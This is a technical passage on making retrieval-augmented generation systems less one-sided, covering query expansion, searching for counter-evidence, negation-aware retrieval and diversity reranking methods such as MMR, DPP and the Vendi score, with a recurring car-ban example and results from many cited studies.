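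Taking turns treats good and bad queries alike, so a query that strays from the subject can fill a place with an irrelevant passage. The order of the queries also matters, because with five places, a position whose query comes sixth gets no passage unless some of the earlier lists overlap. Developers should therefore put one query for each main position first and the paraphrases last.

*Better Together* (Shanian, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses a third method, which scores each passage by its highest similarity to any of the queries. An opposing passage then needs to match only one query well. But a query with high similarity to every passage can dominate the merged list.

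A reranker can undo the benefit of any of these methods. Li and colleagues, for example, pool 50 passages from the original query and its four rewrites, rerank them, and keep the top five. If the reranker compares every passage with "Why is banning cars a good idea?", it may put the opposing passages at the bottom again. For a slanted question, the system could rerank each query's results separately against a neutral version of the question, then merge them.

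### Results on contested questions

Chen and Choi had GPT-4 write several perspectives on each BERDS question, averaging about 44 words each, without seeing the benchmark's own list of perspectives. They ran a search with each perspective GPT-4 wrote, then took passages from each list of results in turn. The table shows how often the top five passages covered every perspective on the benchmark's list. BM25 is a standard keyword search method, and Contriever and DPR use embeddings.

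| Collection and retriever | Searching with the question | Searching with generated perspectives |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, BM25 | 8.2% | 10.4% |
| Wikipedia, DPR | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| Wikipedia, Contriever | 14.4% | 14.8% |
| Sphere, BM25 | 24.7% | 26.2% |
| Sphere, DPR | 3.9% | 2.0% |
| Sphere, Contriever | 30.6% | 33.7% |
| Google results, BM25 | 21.6% | 25.0% |
| Google results, Contriever | 26.4% | 24.8% |

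Coverage rose in six of the eight settings, by 0.4 to 3.4 percentage points, and fell in the other two. The two smallest gains could easily be due to chance. Even the best result left about two-thirds of the questions without full coverage. On Sphere, switching from Contriever to NV-Embed-v2 raised coverage by almost three times as much as the generated perspectives did, with no extra queries. Chen and Choi didn't test the two methods together because of the computing required, so a strong retriever might gain more or less from expansion than these older ones did.

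In *DIVERGE*, Hu, Tandon and Arora (2026) measured the answers instead of the passages. They had each system answer 100 everyday open-ended questions and 100 political and social ones, ten times each. They then scored how much the ten answers to each question differed and how good they were, and combined the two scores into one between 0 and 1.

Adding several rewritten queries to an ordinary RAG system lowered the combined score for all four models on the everyday questions, but raised it for three of them on the political and social questions. With GPT-5-mini, for example, the version of the score that counts distinct claims rose from 0.219 to 0.324.

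Their own system, DIVERGE, raised it to 0.719. It starts with an ordinary answer and lists the viewpoints in it. A model names a viewpoint that the answers so far haven't covered enough, writes a query for it and searches the web. The system favours passages that differ from those it has already found, writes a new answer from them, and checks the answer against the original question. It then adds the new viewpoint to its list and repeats the process. DIVERGE's answers were roughly twice as diverse as those from asking a model the same question ten times without retrieval, and their average quality was less than 2% lower.

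This supports asking explicitly for what is missing instead of rewording the question to get variety. But most users read only one answer, and ten different answers can each be one-sided. If DIVERGE wrote one answer in favour of a car ban and another against, its diversity score would rise, but a resident who saw only the first would be no better informed. A developer would have to combine the viewpoints in one answer and test it for balance. Hu and colleagues also relied on language models to judge quality, and acknowledge that they don't know which measure of diversity best matches what people perceive.

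### Results on questions with known right documents

The other main tests count how often a search finds documents that the researchers had already marked as relevant. Medrano, Verma and Chhabra ran one at the computer company Dell (*Scaling Retrieval Augmented Generation with RAG Fusion*, 2026). They wrote 115 artificial support queries, each based on one article in the company's knowledge base. The baseline searched with the query alone and reranked the results. The expanded version also searched with one rewrite of the query by a language model, then merged the two reranked lists with RRF.

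The three instructions for the rewrite ranged from a cautious rewording to a request for as much variety as possible. The right article was in the top ten for about 51% of queries without the rewrite, but for only 48%, 46% and 44% with it. The drop was only four to seven queries, so chance may explain some of it. The share with the right article in the top three rose by one to four percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

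The limit of ten passages probably explains much of the fall. Under the two more adventurous instructions, the lists shared only about one passage on average. RRF puts the shared passage first and then alternates between the lists, so only the first five or so passages from the original list make the final ten. A correct article ranked eighth by the original query would drop out unless the rewrite also found it. Likewise, on a contested question, an extra query may bring in an opposing passage and push out a better one.

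Shanian and colleagues found much larger gains. They tested 470 questions about a simulated company's documents, and their baseline already reranked results and removed repetitive ones. Searching with the original wording put at least one relevant document in the top ten for 39.2% of questions. The best single method, restating the question with synonyms, did so for 42.9%, and merging the results of four methods did so for 51.7%. The four methods were the original question, synonyms, HyDE and a comparison with an alternative, which for the car ban might be "car ban versus congestion charge". The 51.7% figure comes from one of their three runs.

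Most of the gain came from using queries that failed on different questions, rather than from extra searching. When the system considered more candidates for the original question, it reached only about 44%. On AmbigNQ, a set of ambiguous factual questions, merging the same four methods lowered the success rate from 95.5% for the best single method to 93.1%, and RRF did no better. The methods had retrieved nearly the same documents, so merging them added few new ones.

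Li and colleagues also tested their four rewrites on factual questions. On FreshQA, which requires up-to-date knowledge, the original query alone led to correct answers 69.0% of the time, and adding the rewrites raised this to 76.7%. Using HyDE on its own lowered accuracy to 62.8%, below the original query, perhaps because the model invented its answers from old information. HyDE could have the same problem with a question about this year's car bans.

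None of these three studies tested whether the results included opposing positions. A test based on known documents counts every other passage as a distraction, even one that a reader would need to understand a dispute. So Dell's poor results don't show that queries for opposing positions are useless, nor does the large gain on company documents show that synonyms and comparisons would find a missing side. The studies are more useful for showing how results from extra queries compete for a fixed number of places.

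### Failures and their signs

Query drift happens when a rewrite changes what the user asked. "Effects of banning cars" might become "history of pedestrian streets", which is related but doesn't help the resident decide. Hu and colleagues examined 30 of DIVERGE's poor answers and found that 40% had partly strayed from the user's intent and another 17% gave too much weight to side issues. In the Dell study, the right article came first about 30% of the time when the merged list was reranked against the original query, but only 8% to 16% of the time when it was reranked against the rewrite.

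Li and colleagues always keep the original query among the searches, which limits the damage. Shanian and colleagues also discard rewrites that have drifted from the original (cosine similarity below 0.4) or nearly copy it (above 0.9). Suitable limits will vary with the embedding model. Similarity reflects subject much more than stance, so an opposing query on the same subject will usually pass this check, but the check can't show whether the queries cover both sides.

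Near-duplicate results waste the extra searches. One way to detect them is to calculate the Jaccard similarity of two lists:

Jaccard similarity = passages in both lists / different passages in the two lists combined

If two lists of ten passages share eight, they contain 12 different passages in total, so their similarity is 8/12, or 0.67, and the second query added only two passages. A low similarity is less informative, because different passages can repeat the same ideas. In the Dell study, similarity was only about 0.09 for the more adventurous rewrites, yet Medrano and colleagues found that many of the new passages repeated the same ideas in neighbouring parts of the knowledge base. Six copies of a press release on six websites would also look like six different results. A developer should therefore read a sample and count how many new arguments and independent sources each query adds.

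The rewriting model may also miss a position. Chen and Choi asked GPT-4 for distinct perspectives. For the question "Does an increase in choice lead to unhappiness and stress?", the first three were that choice causes paralysis, that it overloads people, and that it makes them fear regret. These are different arguments for the same answer. It might be better to ask for the possible answers first and then for the main arguments for each.

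DIVERGE's repeated question about what is missing should help, but Hu and colleagues warn that their system may still underrepresent minority perspectives. A model can't write a query for a local objection it has never encountered, such as a market trader's need to unload at dawn. Showing the model some search results before it writes more queries might reveal such an objection. *Query Expansion by Prompting Large Language Models* describes a version that gives the model the top three documents from a first search. But if all three favour the ban, the new queries may favour it too. The most reliable way to find a missing position is to compare the queries with a list of positions that people familiar with the dispute wrote beforehand.

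Extra queries also take time. At Dell, average retrieval time rose from 54.6 to 66.0 seconds with a second query, and rewriting the query took another 0.9 seconds. On the two sets of web questions in Shanian and colleagues' study, the rewriting methods took 9 to 18 times as long as the baseline. Running the searches at the same time would reduce the delay but not the amount of computation.

Some systems save time by using fewer rewrites. When Li and colleagues let a model choose which of the four to use for each question, it picked about 2.5 on average, and the answers became slightly more accurate. Shanian and colleagues simulated a system that expanded a question and searched again only when the first search's top result had a low relevance score. On the company documents, it expanded 39% of the questions and kept about half the gain from expanding them all.

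That rule is unsuitable for finding missing positions. Five passages in favour of a car ban can all be highly relevant, so the system would rate its results highly and never run the second search. The system should run the extra queries whenever a question is contested, whatever the relevance scores.

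## Searching for evidence against the likely answer

Another method is to draft an answer and then search for evidence against its claims. Queries written before there is an answer cover only the objections that someone thought of in advance, while a draft gives the system specific claims to check. For example, the claim that a car ban would cut air pollution could be wrong in ways that a general query about the drawbacks of car bans would miss.

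### From draft to revision

1. Draft an answer from the first set of passages.
2. List the claims that the answer depends on.
3. For each main claim, write down what would count as evidence against it.
4. Search for that evidence.
5. Check that each passage really conflicts with the claim and is good enough to use.
6. Revise the claim, or record that the search found nothing.

The third step has to come before the search, because it is easy to decide afterwards that an awkward result doesn't matter.

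*CounterRefine* (2026) describes a compact version for short factual answers. A model drafts an answer from up to five web snippets. The system searches again using the question and the draft, and the model keeps or changes its answer. One extra search may be enough when the answer is a name or a date, but an answer about car bans contains several claims, and each main claim needs its own search.

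### One claim about car bans

Suppose the draft claims that a ban would cut air pollution. Evidence against this might be that pollution didn't fall after a ban, or that it fell just as much in similar cities without one. The table shows three invented passages that a search might return.

| Passage | How it bears on the claim | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors in one city centre showed no fall in pollution after a ban. | Direct contradiction | Weigh it against the supporting studies, then qualify or withdraw the claim |
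| Pollution fell inside the zone but rose on the ring road. | Limit on scope | Restrict the claim to air inside the zone and mention the ring road |
| Shops in the centre lost a tenth of their trade. | Rival value | Keep the claim, but reconsider the statement that there is a "strong case" for a ban |

The third passage is about shopkeepers' lost trade, not pollution. It matters because some people care more about shopkeepers' incomes than about cleaner air. If the system labelled all three passages "against", it might treat the lost trade as a reason to doubt the air measurements. If it kept only direct contradictions, it would leave out the passage about lost trade again.

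Some contradictions appear only when several documents are read together. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025) distinguishes contradictions within one document, contradictions between two, and conditional ones, where a third document brings the first two into conflict. For example, one report might record a fall in pollution at the Market Street monitor, and another a rise at the cathedral monitor. The two reports conflict only if a third document shows that both names refer to the same monitor.

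### Why retrievers miss disagreement

Similarity search doesn't favor counter-evidence, because a passage that agrees with a claim is usually at least as similar to it as one that disagrees. Instructing the search to find disagreement doesn't reliably help. According to *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026), embedding models given a claim and the instruction "Find statements rejecting" often retrieve on-topic text that takes the wrong side.

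*SparseCL* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) explains why training a model to place contradictory passages close together doesn't solve this. "A ban cleans the air" and "Air quality improves under a ban" both contradict "A ban leaves the air no cleaner", so both would have to be close to it. They would then also be close to each other, and the model would treat two statements that agree as a contradiction.

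Small but important differences between documents barely affect their embeddings. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) gives the example of drug-trial reports that differ only in details such as the dose needed for an effect. The embeddings of such documents had cosine similarities above 0.97. In a test with 40 documents in groups of four, embedding search picked the right document from its group only 20% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

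*NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) tests whether retrievers can handle negation, using 2,556 pairs of nearly identical passages. In one pair, the first passage states that steel replaced nickel in coins except in the United States and Canada, and the second states that it did so there too. Each passage has a question that only it answers, and a retriever passes a pair only if it ranks the right passage first for both questions. Random ranking would pass 25% of pairs, but a retriever that ignores the negation ranks the same passage first both times and always fails. None of the embedding models tested passed more than 12% of the pairs, while three people who each tried ten pairs got them all right.

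Later models have improved unevenly. In *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025), only one embedding model, GritLM-7B, beat chance, scoring 39.0%. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scored 22.6%. Models that read the query and passages together did much better, with OpenAI's o3-mini scoring highest at 77.3%.

Training on negation can harm ordinary search. It raised one embedding model's score on the negation test from 11% to 50%, but the model then scored only 0.06 for ranking ordinary web results. Another version, chosen for performance on both tasks, scored 0.20 on web results and only about one percentage point lower on negation. Training on these pairs also didn't help most types of model with queries that exclude something, such as a request for Dutch flowers other than tulips.

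Recent retrievers also have this problem. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) tested a keyword search and two recent embedding models on six collections in which a language model had rewritten documents to negate some of their facts. The share of subtopics covered by the top 20 results fell in every case, by 5 to 27 percentage points.

A developer can avoid some of this by searching for a finding that would appear in an opposing document. "Pollution rose on the ring road after the car ban" is a better query than "car ban does not reduce pollution", because a retriever may match the second query with pages about bans that did reduce it.

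### Scoring similarity and difference together

*Retrieval of the Best Counterargument without Prior Topic Knowledge* (Wachsmuth, Syed and Stein, 2018) starts from the idea that the best counterargument discusses the same aspects of a subject as the argument but takes the opposite stance. For example, if someone argues that a ban on smoking in public places would be hard to enforce, a good counterargument would cite evidence that people obeyed a similar ban elsewhere.

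They split each argument into its conclusion and its premises, the reasons given for it. If c is a candidate's similarity to the conclusion and p its similarity to the premises, the most successful version of their score was:

score = 0.9 × (c + p) − 0.1 × (the larger of c and p)

They calculated this once from the words and once from embeddings, and added the results. The subtraction penalises text that nearly copies one part of the argument. A candidate with similarities of 0.6 and 0.6 scores 1.02, while one with 1.0 and 0.2 scores 0.98, although both pairs add up to 1.2.

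The researchers tested their method on 1,401 arguments from the debate website idebate.org, where contributors write a reply to almost every argument. The score above picked the right reply 74.5% of the time when the candidates were the replies to arguments on the same side of the same debate, about four on average. The best version found it 60.3% of the time among all the arguments for the opposing side, 7.6 on average, and 32.4% of the time among all 2,801 arguments in the test set, compared with almost zero for guessing. *Revisiting the Role of Similarity and Dissimilarity in Best Counter Argument Retrieval* (Shi, Cao and Nguyen, 2023) describes a later model, trained to learn both similarity and difference, that reached 48.86% on the same collection.

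Most of the success in the 2018 study came from similarity. In preliminary tests, subtracting the second term added at most 2.2 percentage points. Similarity works well on this website because each reply addresses one particular argument. Documents in a company's files or on the web are seldom paired this way. Wachsmuth and colleagues also acknowledge that some arguments have no real counterargument.

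Xu and colleagues add a measure of how two embeddings differ. They expect contradictory passages to match in most respects and differ sharply in a few, so they train a second embedding model to concentrate the difference in a few numbers:

score = cosine similarity + α × sparsity of the difference

sparsity = (√d − L1 / L2) / (√d − 1)

Here d is the number of values in each embedding, L1 is the sum of the absolute differences, and L2 is the square root of the sum of their squares. The weight α is set by testing. With four values, a difference of (0.6, 0, 0, 0) gives L1 / L2 = 1 and a sparsity of 1. A difference of (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3) has the same L2, but L1 / L2 = 2 and the sparsity is 0.

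With one standard embedding model, the added term raised a ranking score (1 is perfect) from 0.600 to 0.909 on web passages and from 0.595 to 0.967 on Wikipedia passages. GPT-4 wrote the contradictions used in these two tests, and some were crude, such as one that described ice hockey as a non-contact sport played on grass. On the human-written arguments from idebate.org, the gain was much smaller, from 0.658 to 0.704.

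Xu and colleagues also tested what happens when a pool repeats the same arguments, as the six reprinted press releases do in the car-ban pool. When they increased the number of paraphrases of each argument from one to three, the score of a model trained on similarity alone fell from 0.471 to 0.228. With the sparsity term, the score barely changed (0.619 and 0.615). Repeated text can therefore push counter-evidence far down an ordinary ranking.

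A simple filter can also work when contradictions use predictable words. *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026) describes separate searches for supporting and contradicting evidence on biomedical questions. The contradiction score was 0.109 without a filter, and with a filter for negation phrases it was 0.766 using embeddings and 0.750 using keywords. A more complex system with a pool of up to 1,200 passages scored 0.023, probably because its penalties suppressed relevant passages. But a filter for words like "not" would miss contradictions that don't use them, such as "pollution rose on the ring road".

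For most developers, the practical choice is to collect a large pool of passages using keywords and embeddings, remove duplicates, and have a stronger model check the rest. As with reranking, this check is too slow to run beyond the pool. Xu and colleagues found that a model that reads two passages together took at least 200 times as long as comparing their embeddings.

### Agents that try to refute their own answers

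Even with a good retriever, an agent may not look for counter-evidence. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason gave to people in 1960. The player sees three numbers, such as 2, 4, 6, and has to discover the rule by proposing other triples. Someone who guesses "even numbers" and tries 8, 10, 12 will be told that the triple fits, even if the real rule is "any increasing numbers". Trying 1, 3, 5, which also fits, would expose the mistake.

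The models mostly proposed triples that fitted their current guess. Instructions to consider opposites or a second, complementary rule raised the average success rate from 42% to 56% among models that reason before answering. Among models that don't, the instruction to consider opposites raised it from about 19% to 25%, but the instruction to consider a complementary rule lowered it to 13%.

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) asked agents that search for documents questions about small collections of invented facts. In some runs, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. The suggestion cut accuracy by 42 to 44 percentage points for two versions of GPT-5.6, mainly because their searches found less counter-evidence. It had no detectable effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. Qwen3-Next usually still found the counter-evidence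 but opened it less often.

Telling models to search for evidence against the leading answer raised accuracy by 23.0 points for Qwen3-Next and 30.1 for GLM-5. It lowered accuracy by 10.5 points for MiniMax M2.5, although that model opened counter-evidence more often. The documents were only about 18 words long and each question had one correct answer, so the effects may not be the same size in real research.

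*FALCA* (Dou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the job of refuting answers to separate agents. A Searcher proposes an answer, and a Falsifier that doesn't share the Searcher's working notes looks for evidence against it. The Falsifier returns a verdict of "reject", "survive" or "uncertain", along with its evidence, the conditions still unchecked and suggestions for further searches. In one case, the Searcher had chosen Alibaba as the company that matched a description. The Falsifier found that the listing year and two details about the finance chief didn't match, and the Searcher moved on to the right company, VNET.

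Adding Falsifiers to a small model raised its average score on five search benchmarks from 51.8 to 55.5, and training the model for this process raised it to 64.7. Without Falsifiers, the trained system scored 52.8 with the same search budget. The gain before training is less convincing evidence that refutation helps, because more than half of it came from a benchmark that mainly rewards collecting many facts, and the score on another benchmark fell.

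All three studies used tasks with correct answers. They show that looking for counter-evidence can correct mistakes, but they don't measure whether it makes answers to contested questions less one-sided.

### Finding an objection to anything

A determined search will find some objection to almost any true claim. In the earlier car-ban example, a study had an 80% chance of finding cleaner air if bans work, so it had a 20% chance of finding no improvement. Among ten independent studies, the chance of at least one such result is:

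1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

If bans don't work, at least one of the ten studies will almost certainly find no improvement, but this is also about 89% likely if bans do work. Learning only that such a study exists therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.89, which is very weak evidence against bans. The system needs to find how many of the ten studies found no improvement and how good they were.

The first safeguard is to search as hard for evidence against the claim as for evidence supporting it, with the same number of queries, in the same collections and to the same depth. The space each side gets in the answer should still depend on the weight of the evidence.

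The second is a quality threshold that the developer sets before searching and applies to both sides. The question "Is this a good counterargument?" is too vague. In *Argument Undermining* (2021), three annotators compared pairs of computer-written replies to arguments. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.41 on which reply was more relevant and only 0.23 on which was more appropriate as a counterargument. More specific questions should help, such as whether the passage reports pollution measurements from before and after a ban.

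The third is to tell the reader how much the system searched. One sentence based on its saved search records is enough, such as "Of 40 passages checked for evidence that bans fail to clean the air, two reported no improvement, and both covered a single street."

### When to stop

An agent will overstate the case against a claim if it stops at the first objection it finds, and understate it if it stops as soon as its draft seems safe. The simplest stopping rule is to give each side the same fixed search budget. Another is to stop searching on each side after, say, five searches in a row find no new evidence above the threshold.

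*Explore Before Committing* (2026) describes a rule under which the agent must either give a final answer, listing the candidates it rejected and why, or list the conditions it hasn't settled and what to search for next. The rule also needs an upper limit on rounds, because some questions never get settled. On one difficult benchmark, Dou and colleagues found that half of the correct answers came within 20 rounds and 89% within 120. Continuing to 200 rounds raised this only to 93%. If the budget runs out first, the verdict should be "uncertain" rather than "survive".

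### What an empty result means

A search that finds no counter-evidence supports a claim only if it would probably have found some had the claim been false. Starting from even odds, the table applies the likelihood ratio to two invented searches that found no counter-evidence.

| Search | Finds credible counter-evidence if the claim is false | Finds it if the claim is true | Ratio for finding nothing | Probability of the claim afterwards |
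|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough search on a well-studied question | 90% | 30% | 0.7 / 0.1 = 7 | 88% |
| Quick search on an obscure question | 20% | 10% | 0.9 / 0.8 ≈ 1.1 | 53% |

A search can find counter-evidence only if someone has studied the question and published the result, the corpus contains it, the retriever returns it, and the checking model identifies it as counter-evidence. Even if each of these five steps had an 80% chance of success given the ones before, the search would succeed only about 33% of the time.

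A developer can test the last two steps on claims that documents in the corpus are known to contradict, counting how often the system finds those documents. If it finds only eight out of 20, an empty result is weak evidence that the corpus contains no contradicting document. Repeating the search with similar queries won't help much, since a retriever that misses a negation once will probably miss it again.

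The first three steps depend on the subject and the collection. Researchers have studied city air pollution for decades, so it is informative if a careful search of the scientific literature finds no evidence against a claim about it. If a company's chatbot searches the company's own files for evidence that a product is unsafe and finds none, the reason may only be that nobody put complaints in those files. The answer should then name the collection, as in "The company's product files contain no reports of injuries", rather than claim that no injuries have occurred.

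## Selecting passages that differ in content

After searching, a system has to cut a pool of perhaps 100 candidate passages down to the few that the model reads. If it keeps the highest-scoring ones, they may repeat each other, like the six reprints of one press release in the car-ban pool. Diversity reranking lowers a passage's score if it resembles passages the system has already chosen. Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues point out in *Finding the Right Balance* that LangChain and LlamaIndex, two widely used toolkits for building RAG systems, both offer it as a single setting, with no guidance on when to use it.

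The usual methods don't measure stance, so they can make an answer less one-sided only if passages that differ in content also tend to differ in stance.

### Maximal marginal relevance

The best-known method is maximal marginal relevance (MMR), introduced by Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*. The system first takes the most relevant passage. It then scores all the remaining candidates, adds the one with the highest score, and repeats this until the evidence set is full:

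MMR score = λ × relevance to the query − (1 − λ) × highest similarity to any passage already chosen

The developer sets λ between 0 and 1. At 1 the method gives the ordinary relevance ranking, and at 0 it selects passages only by how different they are from those already chosen.

Suppose the first passage reports that a car ban cut air pollution, and λ is 0.5. The table shows three hypothetical candidates for the second passage.

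| Candidate | Relevance | Similarity to the first passage | MMR score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy of the first passage | 0.80 | 0.90 | −0.05 |
| Opposing passage in similar words: a ban did not cut air pollution | 0.78 | 0.85 | −0.035 |
| Loosely related passage on the history of pedestrian streets | 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.10 |

The opposing passage, for example, scores 0.5 × 0.78 − 0.5 × 0.85 = −0.035. The passage on the history of pedestrian streets scores highest, although it does the least to help the resident decide.

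Changing λ doesn't help here. With these figures, the loosely related passage ranks first when λ is below about 0.71, and the near-copy does above that. The opposing passage never ranks first because it is slightly less relevant than the near-copy and almost as similar to the first passage. At λ = 0.5, the opposing passage would be chosen next, after the loosely related one, if these were the only candidates, but a real pool usually contains many loosely related passages. An opposing passage with more distinctive wording would score higher.

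Carbonell and Goldstein designed MMR to reduce repetition, and considered plain relevance ranking very appropriate when there are few relevant documents. They suggested that a person exploring a subject start with λ at about 0.3, then rephrase the query and raise λ to about 0.7 to focus on the most important parts. In their pilot study, four of five undergraduates chose MMR over ordinary ranking for a search task. Five people are too few to establish much. A person can also skip an irrelevant search result, whereas an irrelevant passage in an evidence set takes the place of a useful one.

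### Other ways to reward variety

A determinantal point process (DPP) scores a whole set of passages at once. It builds a matrix in which each entry is the similarity of two passages multiplied by the relevance of both, and the set's score is the determinant of that matrix. For two passages this comes to:

score = (relevance of first)² × (relevance of second)² × (1 − similarity²)

This rewards sets in which every passage is relevant and none resembles another. The score is zero if two passages have identical embeddings. In the example, the first passage's relevance is the same in every pairing, so it can be left out. The near-copy then scores 0.12, the opposing passage 0.17 and the loosely related one 0.30, the same order as under MMR.

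There are about 75 million ways to choose five passages from 100, so systems usually build the set one passage at a time. In *Principled and Scalable Diversity-Aware Retrieval via Cardinality-Constrained Binary Quadratic Programming*, Lu and Sidiropoulos (2026) argue that this gives up relevant passages too early. Their method optimises the whole set together. On questions with several correct answers, it achieved a better trade-off between relevance and diversity than MMR or a DPP.

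The Vendi score estimates how many distinct passages a set effectively contains. Rezaei and Dieng (2025), in *Vendi-RAG*, use it to choose passages. A program puts the similarities between all n passages in a matrix, divides by n, and calculates the matrix's eigenvalues, which add up to 1 and show how evenly the content is spread:

Vendi score = exp(−sum of e × ln e), where e is each eigenvalue in turn

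Five identical passages score 1, and five with no similarity score 5. Four copies of one passage plus an unrelated one have eigenvalues of 0.8, 0.2 and three zeros, so they score about 1.65. In the car-ban example, the first passage and the opposing one together count as 1.31 distinct passages, while the first passage and the one on the history of pedestrian streets count as 1.84. The Vendi score ignores relevance, so a system that uses it to select passages has to add a relevance score.

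Aspect coverage starts from a list of what the results should include. A method from 2010 called xQuAD gives each passage credit for the aspects it covers, and reduces the credit for aspects that earlier passages have covered:

coverage gain = sum over aspects of (importance × how well the passage covers it × share still uncovered)

Suppose air quality and shop trade are equally important, with a weight of 0.5 each, and the first passage scores 0.9 for its coverage of air quality. A near-copy gains only 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.045, because only 0.1 of that topic is still uncovered. A passage that scores 0.8 for shop trade, which is still entirely uncovered, gains 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.40. The system combines each passage's gain with its ordinary relevance score.

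Unlike the other three methods, xQuAD can reward an opposing passage in similar words if someone lists "a ban leaves the air no cleaner" as an aspect and the system can recognise passages that support it. Brouillette and colleagues cite a 2012 study of web search that distinguished covering aspects from promoting documents unlike those already chosen. Promoting dissimilar documents alone did not consistently improve on an ordinary ranking.

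### Variety as a goal and variety as a means

Whether diversity reranking works depends partly on what the user wants. Someone browsing film recommendations may want variety for its own sake, and a test that rewards variety will favour diversity reranking by design. But when a question has one correct answer, such as which king appointed a particular official, variety helps only if it brings in a fact the model needs.

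When a question is contested, the user needs to see different positions, so variety of position is part of the goal. Different wording is useful only if it brings in those positions. Even when the retrieved passages include different positions, the model may not use them. Hu and colleagues found that giving standard RAG systems more diverse passages did not necessarily make their answers more diverse.

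### Clean pools and repetitive pools

Brouillette and colleagues studied whether choosing varied passages leads to better answers. Their main test used 7,405 HotpotQA questions, each of which needs two passages from different articles. For each question, every method chose five passages from the same pool of about 100, so any difference in results came from the selection. The table shows the results for the original pools, which contained almost no near-duplicates. The second column counts only needed passages that were in the pool, and the last column shows how often the open model Qwen3.8-27B gave exactly the reference answer.

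| Selection method | Needed passages found | Vendi score | Exactly correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance only | 78.7% | 3.08 | 50.8% |
| MMR, λ = 0.9 | 78.0% | 3.16 | 50.3% |
| MMR, λ = 0.7 | 72.8% | 3.38 | 47.6% |
| MMR, λ = 0.5 | 58.6% | 3.73 | 41.6% |
| MMR, λ = 0.3 | 48.1% | 4.00 | 36.4% |
| DPP | 69.1% | 3.47 | 45.9% |

As MMR's λ fell, the passages became more varied and the answers less accurate. Better tuning would not have helped much, since even choosing the best method for each question with knowledge of the right passages would have improved the selection for only 5.8% of questions. A reranker that reads the query and passage together included 89.6% of the needed passages in its top five, and applying MMR afterwards cut this to 84.6%.

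The researchers then added near-duplicates, made by shuffling the sentences of existing passages, while keeping each pool the same size. At the heaviest level of duplication, selection by relevance alone found only 52.6% of the needed passages because copies filled the top five. MMR with λ at 0.7 found 74.6%. Answers were exactly correct 47.8% of the time with MMR, compared with 41.7% for relevance alone.

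One question, which required the articles "1925 Birthday Honours" and "George V", shows both kinds of failure. Relevance ranking returned the nearly identical honours lists for 1925, 1915, 1924, 1926 and 1927 but missed "George V". MMR at λ = 0.5 also missed it, keeping the 1925 list but filling the other places with articles on Edward VII and three people who had little to do with the question.

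RNG-Score, which the researchers designed, did find him. It penalises a passage that closely resembles a more relevant one, and otherwise leaves the relevance ranking mostly alone. On the original pools it found 79.0% of the needed passages, the same as relevance ranking. But with the most duplicates, its best setting found 65.2%, well below MMR.

MMR becomes worthwhile with only a few duplicates. The researchers counted two passages as near-duplicates if their cosine similarity was above 0.95. On HotpotQA, MMR overtook relevance ranking when between 0.12% and 0.30% of the pairs in a pool were near-duplicates. A pool of 100 passages has 4,950 pairs, and six copies of one press release account for 15 of them, or 0.30%. The threshold varies with the collection and the embedding model, and copies do harm only if they rank high enough to displace a passage the answer needs.

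This test was deliberately harsh, because half the added copies came from the needed passages. The researchers also tried a more natural source of repetition, cutting documents into overlapping 60-word windows as many systems do. When the windows overlapped by three-quarters, MMR beat relevance ranking only slightly on HotpotQA (76.6% to 75.0%), but by much more on MuSiQue (85.0% to 73.2%), whose questions need two to four passages. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims that mostly need one document, tuned MMR made no significant difference however many copies they added, because when one passage is enough, copies of it don't displace anything important.

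### A rule for switching it on

Brouillette and colleagues turned this pattern into a simple rule:

1. Choose the top passages by relevance.
2. Calculate their Vendi score.
3. If the score is lower than the number of separate pieces of evidence the question needs, choose again using MMR. Otherwise keep the first selection.

HotpotQA questions need two pieces of evidence. The rule switched to maximal marginal relevance (MMR) for 0.7% of questions with the original pools and for 93% with the most repetitive ones. Across all levels of repetition, it found 74.8% of the needed passages, compared with 73.3% for MMR at λ = 0.7 and 65.7% for relevance alone. The check takes about 20 millionths of a second per question.

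The researchers took the number of pieces needed from the datasets' labels. A working system would have to estimate that number, and they didn't test how well the rule works with estimates. They also left out open-ended questions.

On a contested question, the rule can detect repetition but not one-sidedness. Suppose a developer specifies that the car-ban question needs two pieces of evidence, one for each position. If the top five passages cover cleaner air, less noise, safer streets, more tourism and the usual exemptions, they might well have a Vendi score of about 3, the average for the original HotpotQA pools. The rule would keep them, even though none gives a reason to oppose the ban.

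### Why other studies found larger benefits

Khan, Hong and colleagues (2026) report in *DF-RAG* that a variant of MMR improved answers by 4–10% over plain retrieval. They cut long texts into chunks and gave the model five of them. With Llama 3.3 70B and 100-word chunks, plain retrieval scored 51.1 out of 100 on HotpotQA for word overlap with the reference answers. Using the best single λ for the dataset raised the score to 53.3, and choosing λ separately for each question raised it to 58.1.

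Most of that gain came from choosing λ separately for each question. One model planned the steps needed to answer the question, and another judged how well each of ten candidate evidence sets supported the plan. This adds a relevance check, so variety may not account for the whole gain. For the best single λ, the researchers picked the highest-scoring value from options that included λ = 1, which is plain retrieval, so the result couldn't fall below plain retrieval. Choosing λ for each question didn't always help. With another model and 200-word chunks, it lowered the MuSiQue score from 31.9 to 28.8.

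Rezaei and Dieng compared Vendi-RAG with Adaptive-RAG, which adjusts its retrieval to the difficulty of the question. Their abstract reports accuracy gains of 4.2, 4.1 and 1.3 percentage points on three datasets, but their results table implies that the gain on HotpotQA was 11.4 points, not 4.2. Vendi-RAG also rewrites the query, searches again and has a model judge each draft answer, so the comparison doesn't show how much the varied passages contributed.

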